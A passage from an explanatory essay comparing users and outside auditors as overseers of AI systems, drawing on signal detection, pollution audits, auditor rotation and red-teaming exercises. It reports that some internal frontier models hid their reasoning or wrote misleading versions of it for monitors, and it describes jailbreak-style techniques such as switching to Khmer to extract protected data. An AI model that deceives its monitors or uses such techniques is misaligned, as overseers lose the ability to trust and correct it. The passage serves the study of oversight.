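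P(impression | faulty) / P(impression | sound) > (1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the strength of the evidence, measured as how many times more likely this impression is if the output is faulty than if it is sound. The right side is the best response criterion, which is (1 − p)/p if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. When 5% of outputs are faulty, the criterion is 0.95/0.05, or 19. When the system improves and only 0.5% are faulty, it rises to 0.995/0.005, or 199, so the overseer should need evidence more than ten times as strong before objecting.

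The table shows what this does to an overseer with a d′ of 2 who always uses the best criterion.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Equal | 19 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | Equal | 199 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 100 times as much | 0.19 | 97% | 43% |
| 0.5% | 100 times as much | 1.99 | 74% | 9% |

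If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the hit rate falls from 32% to 5% even though the overseer is just as skilled as before and decides as well as possible. A steep drop in the share of faults that users catch therefore doesn't prove complacency. But if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the same overseer should still catch 74% of faults when only one output in 200 is faulty. Deleting a company's database could easily be 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, which the user can reverse in seconds. Approving 86% of clearly dangerous commands would therefore be hard to justify in real work.

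The formula applies only after the overseer has looked at a command. Whether to look is a separate decision. Suppose reading a command properly takes ten seconds and catches 80% of bad commands, and each bad command takes five hours to repair. If 0.5% of commands are bad, reading one saves 72 seconds on average, far more than the ten it takes. If only one in 2,000 is bad, reading saves about seven seconds, which is less than it takes. Checking less becomes complacency when the overseer skips checks that would have saved more time on average than they took.

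Users can easily cross that line without knowing it, because they have to estimate p from the faults they notice. Every fault they miss makes the system look more reliable than it is, which gives them a reason to check less and so miss more. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. An average error rate can also mislead users, because an agent that almost never fails at writing tests may often fail at changing a database. An update can also change the agent's error rate suddenly.

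Users may also check less when checking takes more effort. On the service that other companies use to build on Claude, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But complex tasks probably also leave more room for serious mistakes, so they may need human involvement the most.

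People do respond to the errors they see, though perhaps not strongly enough. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them $0.50. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, a total drop of 6 cents. Someone who expected the same error rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions for the tool, but it suggests that people reduce their reliance less than the errors they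 see would justify.

### Do outsiders keep checking?

An outside overseer has no work of their own that depends on the system, which removes one cause of complacency. In the 1993 experiments, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. An auditor who spends half an hour doing nothing but reading an agent's records has much the same advantage.

That advantage may not last through a whole shift. Research on vigilance has long found that people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain their attention efficiently for hours. It describes the decline as a loss of sensitivity, whereas the factory inspectors whom Stanislaw and Todorov discuss had mostly changed their criterion. In both cases, people miss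 more faults because of the time they have spent watching, whether or not they use the system themselves.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered while they supervised an automated system, regardless of how reliable it was. An outsider who distrusts the system could therefore still stop paying attention. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes supervisors of automation as passive because the system rarely fails and leaves them very little to do, though the few interventions it does require are critical. That description fits staff who monitor mental health chatbots from a control room at least as well as it fits a developer, who has to tell the agent what to do next.

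Rare faults are also a problem for any overseer who sees the same outputs. If one conversation in 200 is dangerous, the best threshold for stopping to check is the same for control-room staff as for a user who would lose as much from a needless check or a missed fault. Outsiders may lose less by stopping to check if finding faults is their only job. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a bad command, even though they did not depend on the agent for their own projects and had little to gain from approving it. This suggests that having less to lose by checking is not enough by itself. However, the testers were not true outside overseers, because they were working with the agent when the prompt appeared.

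Outsiders gain more from a change in which cases they review. A clinical safety officer could review only the head scans on which the AI tool and a later diagnosis disagreed. If the tool was wrong in one in five of those cases, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion would be 4 instead of 199, and the officer would have good reason to examine every scan closely. Planting test errors would also make faults more common. However, an officer who reviews only a selection never sees the errors it leaves out, such as a bleed that both the tool and the later diagnosis missed.

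None of these arrangements requires an outsider. A developer could set aside half an hour to read a colleague's agent records with no work of their own open. They would then be as free from competing tasks as the auditor, and would also know from regular use how the agent fails. Researchers could test how much familiarity with the agent and freedom from other work each matter by giving regular users and outsiders the same records, with the same known errors and the same time to read them, both with and without other work to do.

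## Do users or outsiders judge a system more independently?

An overseer can know how a system fails, check it carefully and still have reasons not to object. *Capture* occurs when an overseer's judgement comes to serve the interests of the people under oversight, or the overseer's own interest in the system, and it can occur without bribes or lies. Users and outsiders can both be captured, but in different ways.

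### How capture happens

When an agent writes code for a developer to review, she works faster, and her manager soon plans around the new speed. She spends months learning how to instruct the agent, and most of that effort would be wasted if her company withdrew it. She also wrote the instructions and approved the plan, so a serious fault in the code is partly her own mistake. Objecting takes her an afternoon, but if she lets a fault through, somebody else may have to deal with it months later. For these reasons, she will tend to want stronger evidence before she objects, even if she means well.

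The formula for the best response criterion shows how much an overseer's own costs can affect the share of faults she catches. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty and a miss costs the organisation 100 times as much as a false alarm. An overseer with a d′ of 2 who weighs the costs as the organisation does will catch 97% of the faults. If she instead bears the whole cost of a false alarm but only a tenth of the cost of a miss, her best criterion rises from 0.19 to 1.9 and she catches 75%. Her false-alarm rate also falls from 43% to 9%, which her colleagues might mistake for better judgement.

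An outside tester may depend on the company that built the system, even if it doesn't depend on the system itself. Suppose an AI company picks one of several testing firms, pays it, and decides which version of the model it sees and for how long. A firm that reports serious faults risks losing the next contract to one that reports fewer. A correct objection can therefore hurt the firm as much as a mistaken one, whereas the developer who objects correctly at least ends up with better code. The company's choice can also distort the results even when every tester is honest. If it keeps rehiring the firms that find the fewest faults, lenient firms will grow and strict ones will shrink.

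### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence on how outsiders respond to these pressures comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private firms visit these plants three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The firms have no part in running the plant, but the plant chooses and pays them.

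*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a full set of measurements would usually cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

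Engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the new auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at plants in both groups. The table compares the colleges' readings with the auditors'.

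| Rules | Readings above the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 15.5% | 44.3% | 28.8 points |
| New | 33.1% | 38.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors reported at most 35% of violations under the old rules and at most 86% under the new ones, assuming every violation they reported was real. Pollution varies from day to day, so even honest auditors' readings would differ somewhat from the back-checks, but chance cannot explain why so many of the old readings fell just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

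Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants seem to have made the largest cuts. Honest reports put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

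Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the old results did not come from a lack of skill. To prevent cosy relationships, the old rules let an audit firm serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for false reports. But a plant that had to change auditors could still choose another lenient one.

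Being external therefore doesn't make an auditor independent enough when the audited firm chooses and pays them. The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. With a flat fee but no random assignment, for example, plants would still look for an auditor who would report favourably.

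Back-checks may be harder to do in AI. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent teams may disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer from a model.

### Do overseers go soft with time?

Many regulators try to prevent capture by limiting how long an overseer stays with the same client. An auditor who has worked with a company for ten years is in some ways like a long-term user of an AI system. He knows where the problems usually are, but he has approved the same methods many times and may like the people involved. If familiarity does more harm than good, new auditors should find more problems than long-serving ones.

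Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Audit Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, measured how long errors in companies' accounts lasted. Misstatements lasted about 9.4% less time under short-serving auditors, and 6.4% longer under long-serving ones, than under auditors who had served for a medium length of time. Singer and Zhang also studied the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to find new auditors whether or not their accounts were sound. Misstatements that had begun in 2000 or 2001 ended sooner at these companies than at similar ones that kept their auditor. This is good evidence that new auditors catch errors sooner, although those who took over from Andersen may have had unusual reasons to look hard.

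In *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, however, Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024) found no change in audit quality when they followed the same company and auditor over time. They point out that companies that keep an auditor for many years already differ at the start from those that soon change. This objection could apply to Singer and Zhang's comparison of short and long tenures, but it has less force against the Andersen result, because those clients had no choice about changing.

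It seems to matter whether an audit is taken over by a new person or a new firm. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit must hand over after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, examined over 3,300 clients of six large American audit firms and found no average decline in quality over those five years and little benefit when a new partner took over. New partners spent more hours on the audit, which may have made up for what they didn't yet know. Five years may also be too short for serious harm to develop.

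When a company changed audit firms, the new auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. However, the regulator's inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new auditors' work. Gipper and colleagues attribute the first result to a fresh look and the second to unfamiliarity. Companies rarely change firms, and often do so voluntarily, so trouble at the company may partly explain both results.

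European evidence is similar. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied companies in 29 countries and found that changing the audit firm considerably altered which matters the audit report highlighted, while changing the partner had little effect. New auditors may look in different places without being better at finding errors. In the Netherlands, de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, report a higher probability of errors in first-year audits, though most of the indicators they took from annual reports had no clear link with rotation. In at least 17 first-year audits, the auditors listed the fact that they were new among the most significant matters in the audit.

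The Dutch study also tested whether auditors become stricter once they have no contract left to protect. De Jong and colleagues expected more profit warnings and write-downs in an auditor's last year with a company, but found fewer. A company can issue a profit warning for reasons unrelated to its auditor, so this is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that an auditor's strictness depends on more than the hope of being rehired.

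Government inspectors can be used to study the effect of familiarity apart from the hope of being rehired, because the companies they inspect neither choose nor pay them. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah studied 4,767 visits by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators to factories that make medical devices. Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017) reports that the risk of a later product recall was 21% higher the second time an investigator inspected a plant, and 57% higher by the third. The 57% figure is less certain, because the appendix to the study, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, counts 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

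The inspections also became less informative. When an investigator was new to a plant, a good result predicted a 31% lower risk of a recall than a poor one. After a previous visit by the same investigator, the result no longer predicted the risk of a recall. Returning investigators may have looked less closely, or plants may have learned what those investigators checked. Either seems more likely than investigators only becoming more lenient, since better plants would then probably still have received better results. Siemsen suggested another possibility, that plants relaxed their own standards once they knew the investigator. The study wasn't an experiment, so plants that saw the same investigator again may also have differed in other ways.

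Bank supervision shows how much the choice of overseer can matter. Federal and state regulators take turns supervising some American banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose the more lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) reports that federal regulators downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state regulators did. Capture by local industry may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in staff. The study compares agencies and does not show that regulators become more lenient over time.

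Some officials recommend rotating bank supervisors even without direct evidence of capture. Starling Insights' *US GAO Urges FDIC to Rotate Case Manager Examiners* (2026) describes a letter in which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, to move certain staff between banks. According to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*, the FDIC had replied to an earlier review that neither it nor the GAO had found any capture in four years. As that headline implies, an examiner may also go easy on a bank in the hope of working there, and rotation would not remove that temptation.

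These studies do not support the idea that every long-serving overseer is captured. A new overseer is most likely to help when the old one has stopped checking, and to do harm when the work depends on knowledge that takes years to build.

### Who chooses and pays outside AI testers?

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, have largely decided for themselves which outsiders test those models before release. In November 2025, OpenAI said it offers outside assessors payment or credits for using its models, and that no payment depends on the results. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they plan to publish. A fee that doesn't depend on the results removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but assessors may still hope for another contract. In Gujarat, removing that incentive required someone other than the plant to choose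 the auditor.

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, said in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models. A developer unhappy with METR's findings therefore can't cut its income, but could still cut its access. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the public report.

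The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so a company can't end the institute's work by cancelling a contract. But in 2025 the institute still relied on voluntary agreements to see models before their release, so a company that disliked its findings could have given it less time with the next model or a less revealing version of it.

Testers with poor access to an AI system can write a reassuring report even when they are independent. A tester who has only a few days with a model, or who sees its answers but not its reasoning, may miss a serious problem and honestly report finding none. Making the tester's funding more independent would not help them find it.

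The company that pays for a test does not always want a clean result. Anthropic hired testers to compare with its classifier, and their poor results supported the company's argument. But the testers could hardly tailor their answers to help the company without knowing which behaviour mattered. Keeping overseers unaware of what the client hopes to find partly protects against bias even when the client pays them, though a professional auditor can usually guess.

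### Doubts inside the laboratories

Using a system and depending on its success does not seem to be enough to make people lenient overseers. The staff of AI companies build, test and use their companies' models, and may own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Yet Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

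In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. It also said it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly, and pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security.

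The report is evidence against the simple view that users go easy on a system, but it does not show that staff are generally strict. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, and two dozen sources can't establish how common their view is. Mills also didn't compare staff who use the models heavily with staff who don't. People who build a model may also overestimate its power, because building a dangerously capable one would be impressive.

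Employees have access that most outsiders lack. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An outsider who can use only released products cannot discover this about an unreleased model. Staff may also think about their stake differently from the developer whose agent saves her an afternoon, because a disaster caused by the model could destroy their company and they might feel personally responsible for it.

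These employees judged independently but did not control the decision. Some told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors' reports went to a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas an employee's report goes first to managers who share the company's interest in releasing the model.

### Which part of independence matters?

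When a developer hires outsiders to oversee its system, their independence probably depends most on who chooses them. Gujarat's auditors didn't use the plants' products and could measure the pollution as well as anyone, but they reported honestly far more often once the plants could no longer choose them. Pay also matters, because the fee must cover the work and the payer can reward leniency. But a flat fee would do little to make auditors independent if they still needed the plant's next contract.

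Public inspectors are already paid and selected independently, so the risk is that they become too close to the people they inspect. The FDA results give some reason to rotate inspectors, provided that their successors have the time and records to learn the job.

Users depend less on the developer for their income. A radiologist's salary comes from the hospital, and replacing her with a colleague who has never used the AI tool would lose knowledge that helps her find its mistakes. It would probably be enough to have a radiologist who uses the same tool but did not make the diagnosis review the output. He has no mistake of his own to defend, though he may still like a tool that saves him time. Users whose ratings help to train a system may also reward answers that agree with them.

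Access may be the first obstacle to judging the strongest unreleased models. Mills reports that some people inside and outside AI companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, only their staff would have regular experience of those models. Even an outsider with guaranteed funding and no prospect of another contract could judge only what the companies agreed to show.

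## Who finds more in red teaming, users or outsiders?

Red teamers try to make a system fail, so what they find depends on what they think to try. Testers are hard to compare because nobody knows how many ways a model can fail, so researchers can't calculate what share of them testers found. They can only count the failures found, and that count rises with the number of testers, the hours they spend and the prizes on offer.

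### Who takes part

Company staff know how a product works and can test it before release. Microsoft's red team says in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that it aims to imitate real attacks on whole products, not just on the models inside them. But staff may share the developers' assumptions. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism that in-house teams lack variety and sort harms into categories chosen by developers, though users might describe the same harms differently.

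Hired security specialists know how similar systems fail, but they see only what the client shows them. They tend to report ways for an intruder to get in or get information out. Subject experts may know less about attacks but can judge whether an answer would help someone do harm. Wording can mislead people who lack domain knowledge. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators gave harm ratings as much as 100 points apart to prompts with the same dangerous content in different words.

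Even experienced red teamers disagree about what counts as a failure. Some interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were unsure whether a model fails as soon as it engages with a harmful request, or only when its answer is accurate and usable. A team using the first rule will report more failures from the same answers.

Members of the public bring languages, jobs and experiences that a small staff lacks. But they usually test a finished product and report the kinds of failure the organisers ask for. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They object that such events let the public judge systems companies have already built but not shape those still in development.

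Ordinary users who come across a fault were trying to get something done, so they know what they wanted and often how the wrong answer affected them, but they may not know whether anyone else has had the same problem. Some organisations ask other people to stand in for users. When the research organisation NORC tested an AI assistant for people who care for older adults, it used five of its staff from outside the project, including some non-technical staff who pretended to be lay users. They could notice a confusing answer, but they had no relative at home whose care depended on it.

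### How much red teams know about users

Professional red teams seem to learn little from users. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, and few used research on users to decide which harms to look for. Their answers about whom the work was meant to protect were vague and varied: teenagers, people who easily believe false information, or only the customers of one shopping platform. One participant said he tried to imagine the user's point of view.

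The way companies organised the work partly explains this. Red teaming often took place just before release, too late for the results to affect the early design. One participant helped oversee an AI system that writes comments under social media posts. His team of four worked from a fixed list of keywords and didn't discuss anything beyond it. An outsourced red teamer said that leaders had furiously ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win.

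One red teaming contractor looks for "high-quality users" and places them among its professionals, according to an employee. It used them as extra attackers whose job was to cause disruption, rather than to learn what goes wrong when they use AI normally.

Ren and colleagues recruited most participants through professional networks and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The participants' accounts show how user research can get left out, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

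### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested the same applications in several ways. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning travel. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, a plot spoiler represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

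NIST (2025) tested the applications at three levels. In *model testing*, it sent them a fixed set of prompts. In *red teaming*, it told people to "break" the applications' guardrails. In *field testing*, it told people to seek information they might want in everyday life and to carry on a conversation until they had it.

Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol as a red teamer, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people did. Far fewer contributed to the results. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers to calculate risk scores for three of the applications. Across the whole pilot, seven trained annotators also made 1,582 judgements about 508 conversations.

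The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. Each column covers a different application and task, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Test and judge | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing: annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming: average | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
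| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: average | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each application looked riskiest at a different level of testing: the travel planner in red teaming, the TV guide in field testing and the meal planner in model testing. The meal planner's model test used a short list of scripted requests about hamburgers and hot dogs, and it produced a far worse score than testing with people did. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real requests. They also warn that the score comes from a small sample.

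Annotators rated the red teamers' conversations only slightly riskier overall than the field testers', by 0.17 to 0.46 points. The gap was wider for broken guardrails, which annotators scored at 5.40 in red teaming and 3.26 in field testing for the TV guide, and at 4.24 and 2.50 for the meal planner. The travel planner's scores were closer, at 3.87 and 3.42.

Field testing did worse than red teaming on some everyday faults. For the meal planner, out-of-date information scored 5.12 in field testing and 3.35 in red teaming. It also scored higher in field testing for the TV guide, but not for the travel planner. Low-value information scored about 7.4 in field testing and 4.7 in red teaming for all three applications. This difference may be unreliable, because it would be surprising for three different applications to have almost identical scores. Only two annotators judged this kind of fault,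 and its whole category had only 65 judgements.

The testers' own scores were lower than the annotators' in five of the six possible comparisons. The two groups answered different questions, so the lower scores don't show that testers overlooked faults. A red teamer's score combined only the number of successful attacks and how irrelevant the answers were. The field testers' score was the median of five ratings, including helpfulness and accuracy.

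The exception was the TV guide, which field testers scored at 5.00 and annotators at 3.58. The testers rated it poorly for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but gave it 0.0, the best possible score, on revealing spoilers. Annotators still recorded broken guardrails in the same kind of session. Both groups may have noticed the same fault, because NIST also counts a guardrail as broken when an application withholds information it should give, and someone asking about a series would probably call that answer incomplete.

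Annotators could not always tell whether a guardrail had been broken. Of their 964 initial judgements, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine". In the other 223, an earlier answer had made the question irrelevant. Among the judgements that NIST calls calibrated, 49 were "yes" and 218 were "no", so 18% of the clear answers were "yes", compared with 29% in the initial set. The two sets may cover different conversations, but the number of failures found could also depend on how annotators apply the rule.

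The pilot didn't compare users with outsiders, so it can't show which group finds more. NIST describes the field testers as taking part in "simulated real-world conditions", and they did not already rely on these applications. The red teamers and field testers differed mainly in their instructions, and the pilot did not separately vary experience with the system, domain knowledge or stake in the outcome.

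### Public exercises in the United States and Singapore

Large-scale public red teaming in the United States began at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight companies there in August 2023. They averaged about 74 messages each, so most had little time to learn how any one model behaved.

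Some later exercises selected testers for skill. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the organisers of the ARIA red teaming invited testers from among the 30 highest scorers to a second event, at a security conference in October 2024, to test office software and other products from four developers. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail, but that the government did not publish the report. Although these testers came from the public, they were unusually good, so what they found in two days doesn't show what a typical member of the public could do.

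Prizes attract more effort. Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute that offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 specified ways, and 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. That is an average of 64 successes for each of the 968 combinations of model and misbehaviour, so the total is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses participants found.

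In Singapore, outside experts looked for faults that ordinary users might meet. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes an exercise the agency ran in late 2024. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, tested four models for cultural bias. The organisers told them to behave like harmless users, not attackers. In half a day, they collected 1,335 biased answers.

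In 86.1% of the successful cases, the model gave a biased answer to a single message, which suggests ordinary people could easily receive such answers too. But the percentage partly reflects the scoring system, which encouraged participants to use single messages because the organisers wanted to turn them into automated tests later.

Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased answers and English prompts for 30.6%, although IMDA notes that participants' language skills influenced the split. A staff team that spoke only English could have missed most of these answers, however well it understood the models. Domain knowledge, here of a language and a culture, seems to have helped experts who were not chosen for their experience with the systems.

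More than 300 people from seven countries also took part online. IMDA's summary does not give their results separately, so it cannot be used to compare experts with the public on the same subject. That comparison would have been useful, but it would not have isolated the effect of expertise, because the experts had also attended workshops to define the biases they were looking for.

In a second exercise in Singapore, over 80 participants from 14 countries tested simulated applications for leaks of protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one participant who needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to obtain the data in English, but succeeded at once in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. An application could also protect its data in reply to one message and reveal it when the same message was sent again. Someone who tests once may therefore miss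 a fault that thousands of users making similar requests would eventually find.

### When users do the auditing

Users have exposed failures without being asked to red team. In 2021, Hong Shen, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues called this *everyday algorithm auditing*. Users notice something odd in a product, compare it with what others have seen and test possible explanations together. They may continue for months, even after a hired tester would have moved on to another client.

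In 2022, Michelle Lam and colleagues gave non-technical people a tool called IndieLabel, which helped them examine a system that classifies the sentiment of text (Deng, Wang and colleagues, *WeAudit*, 2025). Companies had also become interested, and in 2021 Twitter offered rewards to people who found harmful bias in how its software cropped pictures.

Deng and colleagues also describe a study in which people with disabilities noticed that AI-generated images often showed disabled people as sad, lonely and inactive, usually in wheelchairs. A tester without a disability might find each picture plausible and never notice the pattern. The participants' advantage came from knowing what disabled people's lives are like and did not require long experience with the image generator, so the study is not clear evidence that users find what outsiders miss.

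In the first study behind WeAudit, Deng and colleagues asked 11 "end users" to look for bias in an image generator, but ten of them had never used one. Participants found more to comment on when their prompts involved places they had lived or jobs and hobbies they knew. Most did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, so recruiting people with useful experience is not enough if nobody asks them to use it.

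Deng and colleagues then built a system that lets people compare images side by side, read each other's findings and write structured reports. For three weeks, 45 people used it to audit Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Practitioners from industry found the reports useful and could imagine adding the system to their own work. Companies often struggle to act on users' complaints when they are as vague as "The pictures are offensive." Developers can check a report that includes the request, the images and the reason they are harmful. But no group of experts audited the same generator for the same length of time, so the study can't show that users found more than experts would have.

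Developers can also give outsiders a formal way to report faults. At DEF CON in August 2024, 495 hackers examined OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) explains that the organisers had moved from seeking isolated prompts that produced a bad answer to having people practise reporting flaws in a single model. *To Err is AI* (2024) adds that the developer's representatives paid participants who showed that the public needed clearer information about the model's purpose, abilities or dangers. Paying on this basis favours people who can demonstrate a general problem over people who have had one bad experience, even a serious one.

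In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who investigate them in good faith, and a way to share reports with every developer whose system might have the same flaw. These measures would help both users and security researchers. Users would probably gain less from legal protection, since they seldom break a product's rules, and more from a form with fields for the details a developer needs.

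### Do outsiders find attacks and users find everyday harms?

If outsiders find attacks and users find everyday harms, as is often said, the difference may come largely from what organisers ask each group to do. In ARIA, red teaming produced more broken guardrails and field testing produced more out-of-date information for two of the three applications, but NIST had told the red teamers to attack and the field testers to do everyday tasks. In Singapore, outside experts with everyday instructions found everyday harms, and in China at least one company had users act as attackers.

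Instructions can affect results even when the testers are identical. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises in 45 ways and gave them to an AI model, which used the same method throughout to make 22,500 attacks on five other models. Very general and very specific descriptions of a risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included definitions of harm.

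All the attackers in this experiment were AI, so people might respond differently. But real exercises vary in much more than wording. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people, and found that the time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. If specialists with two weeks find more than volunteers with half an hour, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the specialists' skill and how much from the extra time.

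No study with human testers appears to have given regular users and outsiders the same instructions, time and rewards. Such a study would need to split both regular users and newcomers into two groups, one told to attack the system and one told to use it for ordinary tasks. The regular users and newcomers would also need similar domain knowledge. Judges who didn't know which group had produced each conversation would decide what counted as a fault and remove duplicates.

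The overlap between the groups' findings would also give a rough idea of what everyone had missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. If users find *a* different faults, outsiders find *b*, and *m* faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is

total ≈ a × b / m

Suppose users find 40 faults and outsiders find 30, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Together they have found 58, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. The estimate assumes that a fault found by one group is as likely as any other to be found by the second. It will be too high if users and outsiders have different strengths, because their lists will overlap less, and too low if some faults are obvious to everyone, because the lists will overlap more.

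## Whose ratings should a model be trained on?

A red team's findings change a model only if its developer acts on them, but ratings can change it directly. Developers ask people to score a model's answers, turn the scores into a *reward signal*, and train the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The raters may be users judging their own conversations, or outsiders judging conversations they had no part in. Neither group fully oversees the model, because raters can't stop an answer or withdraw the model, but their combined ratings influence how the next version behaves with everyone.

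### How a rating becomes a reward

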